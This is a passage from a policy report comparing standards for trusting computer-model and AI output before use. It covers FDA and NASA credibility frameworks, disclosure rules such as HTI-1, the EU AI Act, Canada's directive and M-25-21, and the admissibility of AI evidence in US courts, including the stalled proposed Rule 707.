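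V&V 40 covers models built on physics, such as a simulation of the stresses in an implant. Engineers can use the laws of mechanics to argue that such a model will stay accurate somewhat beyond the conditions in which it was tested. A model that has learned patterns from patient records usually has no comparable theory to support it, which is a reason to require test data that match the actual use more closely. In step 4, the FDA accordingly asks how the sponsor collected, labelled and separated its data.

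NASA took a different approach in NASA-STD-7009, the standard for models and simulations that it wrote after the loss of Columbia. The 2008 version grades a model's results on eight factors, each from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. NASA has since revised the list. The last column below applies the 2008 factors to the wage-match program.

| Factor | What it covers | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
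| Verification | Whether the program calculates correctly | The division by thirteen is right |
| Validation | Whether results agree with reality | Nobody has compared flags with weekly payslips |
| Input pedigree | Where the input data came from, and how good they are | Employers' returns, some with errors |
| Results uncertainty | How well analysts know the margin of error | The program gives no margin |
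| Results robustness | How much the result changes when inputs or assumptions change | A different start date can reduce the debt to zero |
| Use history | How the model has performed before | Two years of use, with no count of successful appeals |
| Management | Control over versions and procedures | The office records every release |
| People qualifications | Training and experience of those who build and run it | Vendor staff who have never handled a claim |

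Analysts report the grades to the decision maker together with the result, its uncertainty and a warning if they used the model outside its limits. They list each grade separately because an average can hide a low one. For example, a model with seven grades of 4 and a 0 for validation averages 3.5, although nobody has shown that its results match reality.

### A graded report or a threshold?

With NASA's graded report, weak evidence lowers a grade, but decision-makers can still consider the result. A manager who sees a 0 for validation may still rely on the model, and is then responsible for that choice. Under a threshold, nobody may use the output for the proposed purpose unless the evidence is sufficient. The EU's rule on chemical predictions outside a model's domain is a threshold. Step 7 of the FDA draft comes close to one, although the FDA and the sponsor set the level case by case and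 the sponsor can try again with a narrower use.

A graded report and a threshold therefore treat missing evidence differently. If nobody has tested the wage-match program on people who changed jobs mid-quarter, a graded report passes the $2,800 flag to the officer with a low grade. She might discount it heavily or hardly at all. A threshold stops her from counting the flag towards recovery until somebody obtains the weekly wages.

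A graded report works only if the decision maker reads the grades and acts on them. Columbia's managers might have found a grade of 0 in a fixed place harder to overlook than a line at the bottom of a slide, but they could still have accepted the reassuring conclusion.

A threshold protects people only if the institution has an acceptable fallback. For Drug A, the hospital stay is a good fallback, though it costs money and takes a day of the participant's time. The benefits office can write to the employer. A flight controller with an hour to choose between two dangerous options may have nothing except a doubtful model. A rule that hides its output could leave her worse off, so she needs to see the output with an honest grade of its reliability.

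The benefits office could use both designs, with a graded report for sending letters and a threshold for taking money. This would also reduce the temptation to inflate grades, since a flag with a low grade would still be useful.

The FDA has proposed a standard less strict than a threshold for methods, including computer models, that replace animal tests. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) explains that under draft guidance from March 2026, a method without formal validation may still help answer a specific safety question if it suits that purpose and the FDA weighs it with other evidence. The agency also warns that its use of a method in one review is not general approval.

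### Who rates the risk?

Both designs depend on ratings that require judgment, and the first person to assign them is often the one who wants to use the model. A benefits agency that compares $2,800 with its annual budget would call the consequence low, but the same sum may be two months' rent for a claimant with no savings. The FDA accepts that assessing model risk takes judgment. It tells sponsors to consider the severity and probability of harm, but it offers no scale for translating them into "low" or "high".

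The FDA's main remedy is to strongly encourage sponsors to share their risk rating and test plan with the agency before they run the tests, when they don't yet know which rating would suit them. This protection is weaker for systems that track side effects after a drug is on sale. Companies generally keep their documentation for these systems themselves, may complete all seven steps without consulting the FDA, and show the results if an inspector asks.

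No outside regulator reviews a benefits office's test plan. The office could publish its ratings and let a claimants' organisation challenge them, which costs little. Neither regulatory review nor public challenge makes the ratings objective, but a written rating with reasons gives an opponent something specific to dispute.

### Calling the output advisory

An institution can also make its model risk look lower by describing a program as a mere aid. The FDA limits this effect because sponsors have to rate the consequence of a wrong decision separately from the model's influence, so an "advisory" label can lower only the influence rating. For Drug B, the influence falls because staff actually measure some of the vials, rather than because of a label. The consequence stays high, and the model risk falls no lower than medium.

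However, the draft has a gap. It excludes AI that a sponsor uses for efficiency, such as drafting a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A language model that omits a side effect from a summary could affect safety, but the sponsor is the first to judge whether the exclusion applies. The same doubt applies to Elsa, the FDA's own language model, which Bilodeau describes as taking on support tasks such as writing and summarising reports. If a reviewer reads only the summary of a report, that summary may greatly influence the review. The draft is addressed to industry and does not cover this use.

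Institutions could measure how much a model's recommendations influence decisions. Suppose a benefits office takes 200 similar flagged files and hides the flag from the officers in a random half. Officers order recovery in 60 of the 100 files where they see the flag and in 15 of the 100 where they don't. The flag then accounts for about 45 recoveries in every 100 files, even if the office manual calls it "advisory". A difference near zero would support that label, but it would also raise doubts about whether the program is worth paying for. The test is cheap, but it isn't suitable for decisions where withholding a correct warning could seriously hurt someone.

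### When the existing practice is worse

Strict evidence requirements can keep out a model that is better than the practice it would replace. In the Drug B calculation, a factory without the AI system would rely on measuring 50 vials and, nine times out of ten, would miss all 20 underfilled ones. A system that caught only half of the underfilled vials would be an improvement, even if the manufacturer could not prove its exact accuracy. The FDA's two ratings cover the model's role and the harm from a wrong decision, but not how often the current method goes wrong.

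The most serious objection to a strict standard is that it could block a program that makes fewer mistakes than the existing practice. The best response is to test the existing practice as well. If officers working without software wrongly pursue 10% of the claimants they investigate, a program that wrongly pursues 5% of the same people deserves consideration, even though 5% sounds bad. Without that comparison, neither the program's supporters nor its critics know which option harms more people. The comparison also has to include the number of investigations. A program that halves the error rate but opens five times as many investigations would wrongly pursue two and a half times as many people.

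Another response is to accept weaker evidence at the start and watch the results closely. Mintz reports that the FDA's device centre is considering this for generative AI, because nobody can test every question a user might ask. The centre would accept more uncertainty before approval in return for repeated benchmark tests afterwards, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance.

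This exchange makes sense only when errors are found in time to correct them. If a participant in the Drug A trial has a reaction at home, the sponsor will probably hear about it, though perhaps too late to help that person. A claimant who repays $2,800 she never owed may not know the office made a mistake. If she doesn't appeal, her case looks the same in the records as a correct recovery. To find such errors, the office would have to keep checking a random sample of completed recoveries against weekly wages.

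## What must suppliers and agencies disclose before use?

An office that checks completed recoveries finds its mistakes only after claimants have paid. Disclosure rules are meant to provide the relevant facts earlier by requiring the people who build or run a program to describe it before anyone relies on it. The table compares four of these rules: a US rule for health software known as HTI-1, the EU's AI Act, a Canadian directive for federal departments, and memorandum M-25-21 from the US budget office, which covers federal agencies.

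| Rule | What must be told | To whom | Who verifies it | Does a gap block use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Users of the health record software | Certifiers check that the software can show the facts, but not that they are true | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Instructions for use, and in some cases a rights assessment | The institution using the system, and a regulator | Usually the supplier itself | Partly |
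| Canada's directive | An impact assessment and a summary of the expert review | The public | Experts, for all but the lowest impact level | Yes |
| M-25-21 | An impact assessment, a yearly list of AI uses and any waivers | Agency officials; the public sees the list and summaries of waivers | A reviewer elsewhere in the agency | Yes, unless an official grants a waiver |

Disclosure works as an intake standard only if someone must stop when a fact is missing. HTI-1 never required that, and ONC, the office that wrote it, has now withdrawn the disclosure requirement.

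### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

ONC certifies the software in which American hospitals keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts, as The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having it. Certification therefore let ONC regulate tools that run inside this software, such as the Epic sepsis model, even where no other regulator reviewed them.

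ONC (2024) used that power in HTI-1, which it published in January 2024 partly to improve "algorithm transparency". A developer whose certified software included a predictive tool had until the end of that year to supply 31 "source attributes" for it, a set also called a model card. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists nine categories of attribute, which the table applies to a sepsis alert.

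| Category | A question it could answer about a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Details of the tool | Who built it, who paid for it, and what does the score mean? |
| Purpose | Is it supposed to find patients whom doctors have not noticed yet? |
| Uses the developer cautions against | Should nurses disregard it in the first hour after admission? |
| Development inputs | Does it use antibiotic orders, and whose records did it learn from? |
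| Fairness process | Did the developer compare older and younger patients? |
| External validation | Has anyone tested it at a hospital that had no part in building it? |
| Performance measures | How many of its alerts are correct? |
| Ongoing maintenance | Who would notice if it got worse? |
| Update schedule | When will the next version arrive? |

The information in the fourth row could have helped hospitals avoid some problems with Epic's first model. If a committee had seen antibiotic orders among the inputs, it could have asked, before any outside study, how well the model would find patients nobody had started treating.

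HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) states that users had to be able to access a plain-language description through direct display, drill-down or a link. HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools.

However, ONC set no pass mark, so a developer could report a poor result and remain certified. For several attributes, including the results of external validation, the software could show that no information was available. Such a blank is useful to a hospital that treats it as a reason to hold a tool back, but HTI-1 did not require hospitals to do so.

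### Why ONC removed the label

In December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would drop 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). The proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The final rule of 28 October 2026 drops only 14 criteria, but it does remove the model card. From 28 December 2026, ONC no longer requires source attributes or risk management for predictive tools.

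In the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the office argues that fewer requirements will leave developers more time for what hospitals need and let more companies compete. The health department puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, a figure that covers much more than model cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's three reasons for dropping the cards in particular:

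- Clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients.
- The cost of compliance discouraged investment.
- The safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The evidence for the first reason came from developers, as The National Law Review notes. They have an interest in the outcome because they write the cards, but the finding is plausible. A nurse who sees an alert needs to know whether to call a doctor, and a description of the training data won't help her much.

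Most commenters on the label wanted ONC to keep it. Some disputed who its readers were, arguing that hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams used it to decide whether to switch a tool on. Those teams might open the label twice a year, so a count of clicks at the bedside would show almost no use even if every hospital committee relied on it. To find out whether the label was worth its cost, ONC would have had to ask the committees how often an entry had changed a purchase, a setting or a contract.

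ONC's own *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised clinicians to tell their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" HTI-1 also required that people using the software at work have access to these attributes. If those people were the wrong audience, ONC could have dropped the requirement to give them access and kept the requirement to document the attributes. The Regulatory Review had suggested something similar in August. Developers would publish the same attributes in a machine-readable form, with a version number, so that hospital committees, insurers and accreditors could keep checking them. ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but removed the source-attribute requirement.

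The third reason, that other regulators do this work, is the weakest. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule applies to them, but it places duties on the hospital, which then needs facts that only the developer has. California Attorney General Rob Bonta compared the model card to a nutrition label in his letter opposing the change (California Attorney General, 2026). He adds in his press release, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (2026), that hospitals will find it much harder to comply with state and federal discrimination law without the card. In 2024, ONC had already told clinicians that HTI-1 would help them get information they needed under the nondiscrimination rule.

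Commenters also disputed the savings. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports their argument that the rule only moves work from developers to hospitals, which will have to verify products themselves, and that suppliers may charge extra for features that used to be standard. ONC replied that customers probably pay for those features already and may now see a separate price. But ONC assumes in its own estimate that developers will invest the savings in new technology instead of directly cutting prices, so hospitals should expect to do more checking without paying less.

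### What a hospital can still put in a contract

ONC still allows model cards, and developers have already written them for tools now in use. A hospital that asks for an existing card should usually get it. Cards will be harder to get for new tools and new versions, because nobody has to write them.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to make the 31 attributes a term of the purchase agreement and to require them again with every update. A contract can also ask for things that HTI-1 never guaranteed:

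- a reason for every blank entry, and the right to keep the tool switched off until the supplier fills it
- advance notice of a new version, and the right to stay on the old one while the hospital tests the new one
- the scores and timestamps that a silent test needs
- permission to share the results with other hospitals

Judging by Black Book's survey, the right to stay on an old version would be new for most buyers.

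Some hospitals had built HTI-1 into their own checks. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing clinical AI, makes the source attributes a required item on its intake checklist. It points out that a supplier who could not provide them was breaking the certification rules, which gave the hospital a ready argument for disclosure. From 28 December the hospital can still require the attributes, but the supplier can lawfully refuse, and the hospital then has to decide whether to accept the tool without them.

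A large hospital group can probably win that argument more often than a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year. Bargaining separately also wastes effort. If 200 hospitals each spend five hours negotiating for a card that takes the supplier 40 hours to write, they spend 1,000 hours in total. Less effort may be wasted if a few large customers insist on a card, since the supplier can then send the same one to everyone. Hospitals could speed this up by agreeing on a common contract clause.

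### The EU's instructions for use

The EU's AI Act also places duties on both the supplier, which it calls the provider, and the institution that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, as well as many systems for hiring and credit scoring.

Article 13 requires the supplier to send instructions for use with the system. They have to be clear enough for the institution to interpret the output, and they cover:

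- the intended purpose, and foreseeable uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- the accuracy that the supplier measured and that users can expect, with anything known to affect it
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people, and details of the input, training and test data
- changes to the system that the supplier has planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight
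- maintenance, including software updates, and how to collect the system's logs

This is close to the American model card, but "where appropriate" lets the supplier decide whether a benefits office needs separate error rates for people who change jobs mid-quarter. For most high-risk systems outside biometrics, the supplier also assesses its own compliance, which it must do before selling the system. Regulators can order changes or a withdrawal later.

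Article 26 requires the institution to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out. Where the institution controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, which would preserve part of a provenance record. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. A public authority may not use a system that the supplier should have registered in the EU's database but didn't.

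A supplier that provides incomplete instructions has broken the law, but Article 26 does not require an officer to disregard a flag when the instructions omit the error rate for people like the claimant. An institution that wants such a rule has to write its own.

Article 27 also requires an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants would not have to do it. The institution describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the regulator of the results but doesn't have to wait for approval.

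People affected by a decision get less information than the institution making it. Article 26 requires the institution to tell them when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by such a decision ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has no right to the instructions for use, so she may learn that a program flagged her without learning how often it is wrong.

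None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as benefits and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, these duties might not apply to the wage-match program. The act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a quarter's wages by thirteen is such a rule, as was Robodebt's income averaging. An agency that replaced the program with a language model would take on all these duties, but if it kept the averaging rule, it could go on making the same mistake without disclosing the error rate to anyone.

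### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids that gap. It binds federal departments and covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision, including systems built on fixed rules. It would cover a Canadian federal version of the wage-match program even if an officer signed every recovery.

Before launch, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, with more duties at higher levels.

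| Level | Likely effects | Expert review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system alone | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | One expert, or an article in a peer-reviewed journal | The system alone | None |
| III | High, lasting, hard to reverse | As for level II | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
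| IV | Very high, permanent, irreversible | Two experts, or a journal article | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Before the system goes into service, the department must publish the results of the assessment and, for levels II to IV, the expert review or a plain-language summary of it. People affected by the system get notice that it is in use, an explanation of the decision and information on how to challenge it. The government must keep the right to access and test proprietary software, so a supplier cannot cite trade secrecy to stop an auditor or a court from seeing how it works.

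The reviewers can come from universities, other government bodies or a contractor, so they need not be strictly independent. But their reviews are public, so a claimants' organisation can use them. A department can publish an unfavourable review and still launch the system, at least at level II, where no one more senior has to approve the launch.

Most of the protection depends on the level, and the department scores itself. The questionnaire adds up points for risk and separately for safeguards. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the department may deduct 15% from the risk score. Good safeguards should count, but this deduction can remove one of the main safeguards by moving a system to a lower level. Level III begins just above half of the maximum, so a system with a risk score of 56% would drop to level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision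 or the deputy head to approve it.

### M-25-21 and the duty to stop

The US budget office issued M-25-21 to federal agencies on 3 April 2025. Its main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Access to government services and benefits is included. For such systems an agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

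1. Test the system before use, under conditions close to the real ones.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor the system for declining performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, with a way to intervene.
6. Offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Ask users and the public for feedback.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. If a supplier will not reveal its code or data, the agency should still test the system, which it can do by sending queries and examining the answers.

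Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to implement and document the practices. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. This is the clearest consequence for a gap in any of the four rules, and it applies to systems already in service, which officials find much harder to give up than a proposal.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding, in writing, that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must reconsider each waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons. If there are no waivers, the officer must say so publicly. Small, time-limited pilots can also go ahead without all seven practices.

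Outsiders can count an agency's published waivers, but a low count may mean either that the agency complies everywhere or that it has classed few of its systems as high-impact, since other systems need no waiver. The high-impact category covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for certain decisions, which leaves an agency room to exclude a system by calling its score merely advisory. Hiding the score from reviewers in a random half of files and comparing the decisions would test that label, but M-25-21 doesn't require this.

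The memorandum's seven practices also omit its 2024 predecessor's requirement that agencies notify individuals when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. People who don't know that AI was involved are unlikely to ask for human review.

### When the government re-scores an audit

The US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes ONC, also uses AI to judge the organisations it deals with, through its AERO programme, which re-scores audit data. Even before HTI-5, the model card would not have helped an organisation that got a bad score, because HTI-1 covered only certified health record software, but M-25-21 does bind the department.

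Suppose a clinic with federal grants learns that a model has rated its latest audit high risk. Unlike most people who face a machine's recommendation, the clinic has its own copy of the source. If the department names the findings behind the score, the clinic can check them against the audit and see whether it has since corrected the problem. It could easily tell if the model had mistaken last year's resolved finding for a new one.

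The clinic cannot learn from the audit report how the model turned findings into a score. It would need the provenance record, the weight of each kind of finding and the error rate on audits that people had scored by hand. M-25-21 gives the clinic no right to any of these. The department's public list of AI uses might briefly describe the system and show whether the department considers it high-impact. If the department treats the score only as a way to choose which files its staff read first, it can class the system as not high-impact, and then it does not even have to test the system before use. The memorandum's definition of high impact includes effects on organisations, but its promise of human review refers to individuals.

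The clinic could request the records under freedom of information law, but that can be slow. Nonalgorithmic describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue for records about WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments. The records showed that in the pilot's first three months, Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers without announcing it. The hospitals and patients dealing with those suppliers could have used that information at the time.

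It would be quicker for the clinic to ask the department which audit finding it relies on and respond to that finding. If the data come from the yearly audits that large recipients of federal grants must undergo, federal rules already require the agency to state in its written decision on a finding whether it upholds the finding and why. An official then has to defend a statement about the clinic's accounts, which the clinic can dispute with invoices and bank records. This does not help if the score has only moved the clinic to the front of the queue for investigation, because the department has not yet made a decision that it must explain.

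## When can a court refuse to consider machine output?

A judge can exclude evidence before the jury hears it. Jurors who never see a risk score can't give it too much weight, however precise it looks. The protection is weaker in a trial without a jury, because the judge who excludes the score has usually already read it.

Suppose federal prosecutors charge the woman at the benefits office with fraud and want to show the jury the wage-match flag. If the flag is relevant, the court will decide whether to admit it mainly by asking if it is genuine and if it is reliable.

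### Genuine and reliable

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires *authentication*, which means that the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party claims. For a computer's output, a witness can describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can instead certify the output in writing. The threshold is low, so a judge who doubts that a record is genuine must still admit it under this rule if a reasonable juror could find it genuine.

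Rule 702 covers expert testimony and is stricter. The party offering it must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that help judges assess a method, none of which is decisive on its own.

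| Daubert factor | The wage-match program |
|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | They could compare flags with weekly payslips, but nobody has |
| Have other specialists reviewed it? | No |
| What is its error rate? | Unknown for people who start a job mid-quarter |
| Do standards control how people use it? | The office has a written rule and records every release |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | The Department of Labor says a quarterly total is not enough |

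The flag would easily pass Rule 901, since a clerk can confirm that the program produced it from that employer's return. It should fail Rule 702, because a quarterly total is not sufficient data for a finding about particular weeks. But Rule 702 applies to expert testimony, so if the clerk hands over the printout without offering an opinion, prosecutors can argue that the stricter test does not apply.

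### Three exclusions

New York and Washington use an older test than Daubert, named after the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*. Under this test, a court can refuse evidence if specialists in the field do not generally accept the method behind it.

In *Matter of Weber* (New York, 2024), an expert used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his estimate of what a trust had lost by keeping a property. He could not remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. On several computers, the court asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The judge refused to accept the AI-assisted calculations without evidence that Copilot was reliable. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a Frye hearing.

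The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, so the missing record of prompts and sources is a better reason to reject the calculation than the variation between them. Both sides could have checked a spreadsheet that used the fund's published prices. The judge also found other faults in the expert's estimate, so the outcome did not depend on Copilot alone.

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with three murders offered a phone video that a videographer had sharpened with an AI program. A prosecution expert testified that the new version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. Roughly 15 of every 16 pixels therefore had no counterpart in the recording. The judge excluded the sharpened version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and because arguing over it could confuse the jury and take up too much of the trial. The defence could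 still use the original recording, so excluding the sharpened version would have harmed the defence less if it was a mistake.

*Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) concerned a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings. The state's expert, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, had used GPT-4o to help draft his sworn declaration, which contained invented citations. The federal judge excluded the declaration because swearing to false statements had destroyed his credibility with the court, though she did not object to his use of AI. She also refused to let the state file a corrected version, but she declined to block the law even without his evidence.

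In all three cases, someone had prepared the material and could answer for it. Lawyers can likewise question an expert to find out what they asked a chatbot. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a federal magistrate judge who ordered an expert to hand over her prompts as part of her methodology, though the order is on hold pending review. In a Texas case about a factory explosion, an engineer hired by 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The opposing lawyers called him as a witness, and the jury heard about the chat history. The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault, though nobody can tell how much the chat history contributed.

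### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to close

Nobody can question a printout as they would a witness. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt University law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules mostly work, but that none directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

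*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence and is chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposed a new Rule 707 to cover such evidence.

The version published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. If a witness offering the same conclusion would have had to satisfy Rule 702, the court could admit the output only if it met that rule's four requirements. The output of simple scientific instruments was exempt, and National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives thermometers and scales as examples. Under this version, prosecutors could no longer avoid the reliability test by having a clerk hand over the wage flag.

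The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the supporters because, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

Critics most often objected to the words "machine-generated". WLF (2026), a comment from the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, points out that these words literally cover a computer printout. The National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice feared the rule would lead courts to treat location data and surveillance footage, which they routinely admit, more strictly. Other critics expected the rule to require experts whom poorer litigants could not afford.

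The committee's revised draft responds to several of these comments.

| Objection | Change in the revised draft |
|---|---|
| "Machine-generated" covers too much | The rule covers "artificial intelligence", with a definition from a 2020 federal law |
| Nobody knows what a "simple" instrument is | The exemption is gone, but the rule does not apply to facts a court may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
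| Opponents need time to respond | The party offering the output must give reasonable notice |
| Output could come in without any expert | An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced it, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |

The new definition may still be too broad. It covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, that includes the wage-match program, which only divides by thirteen. This would be useful in the woman's case, but it could also cover a lot of office software.

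The draft's explanatory note is more useful to somebody writing an intake standard. It tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. They should also consider what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, whether independent evaluators have had access, and how much the opposing party has learned about how the system works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. An expert can overcome that objection by describing the system's training and showing a low error rate in validation studies.

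### Why the committee waited

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. The changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, and members first wanted AI specialists and practising lawyers to examine the new draft. They needed help defining artificial intelligence and working out how a party could prove that AI output was reliable. They also hoped to learn whether courts needed the rule.

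The Department of Justice told the committee that it would prefer not to have Rule 707. It said the problem of AI evidence offered without an expert had not yet appeared in court, and argued that judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a copy of a phone's contents from a program's conclusions about patterns or relationships in them. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge can currently admit such conclusions through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

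Prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defense lawyers have to contest it, so both sides have an interest in when courts can refuse it. Counting how often lawyers offer such evidence and how judges rule on it would be more informative than either side's impression.

Deepfakes raise the question of authenticity. The committee's count comes from a survey answered by 931 federal judges, 15 of whom had faced a claim that an item was a deepfake. The count leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. The committee's draft Rule 901(c) would require the challenger to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the item. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was probably authentic, which is more than Rule 901 now requires.

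Honest challengers could fail at the first step if good fakes leave no trace, but a file's history can still reveal a fake. Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence* describes a California case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, in which a judge noticed a speaker's flat expression and odd rhythm in a video. The court ordered the parties who had filed the video to produce its metadata, found at least two AI-made exhibits and dismissed their case. The court did not have the money or expertise to examine the other exhibits.

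The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software and that the committee appeared split, but it mentions no vote on either draft. According to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*, an OpenAI adviser doubted that there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future, while Furman said that courts had not yet seen many deepfake cases.

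By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Even if they quickly changed their minds, it would take years to have any effect. In May, *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away.

Ontario has moved faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts they used, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Some Ontario lawyers objected, as the Department of Justice did, that existing law was enough.

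### Would a special rule keep bad output out?

Some opponents of Rule 707 argue that it would let in more unreliable evidence. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) makes that argument about the published text. A lawyer who would not now risk offering a chatbot's analysis without an expert might read the rule as instructions for doing so. *AI in the Courtroom*, by the law firm Steptoe, treats the same possibility as an advantage, describing the rule as giving defendants in financial crime cases a "defined pathway" for an AI-driven accounting report.

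Who is right depends on how much unreliable output judges already exclude. Suppose parties offer 100 unreliable outputs without an expert, and the rule would admit 20 of them because their validation studies look impressive. If judges now exclude 90 because nobody can vouch for them, the rule makes matters worse by raising the number admitted from 10 to 20. If judges now exclude only 30, the rule is a large improvement because it cuts the number admitted from 70 to 20. The rule could also change how many outputs parties offer. A witness at the January hearing, whose testimony appears in a packet from U.S. Courts (2026), thought parties were unlikely to make such offers at all.

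The revised draft reduces the danger by usually requiring an expert to establish reliability before trial. The party could still present the output to the jury without an expert, leaving the opponent with nobody to cross-examine. The draft note suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Another version the committee considered would have required an expert at trial too. That would prevent parties from presenting output to the jury without an expert, but it would also exclude the output of a thoroughly tested system whenever a party could not afford a witness.

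Bellin looks instead to the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as true. The committee thought that rule probably didn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. But if the rule were extended from people's statements to machines', the inability to cross-examine a program could equally be a reason to exclude its output.

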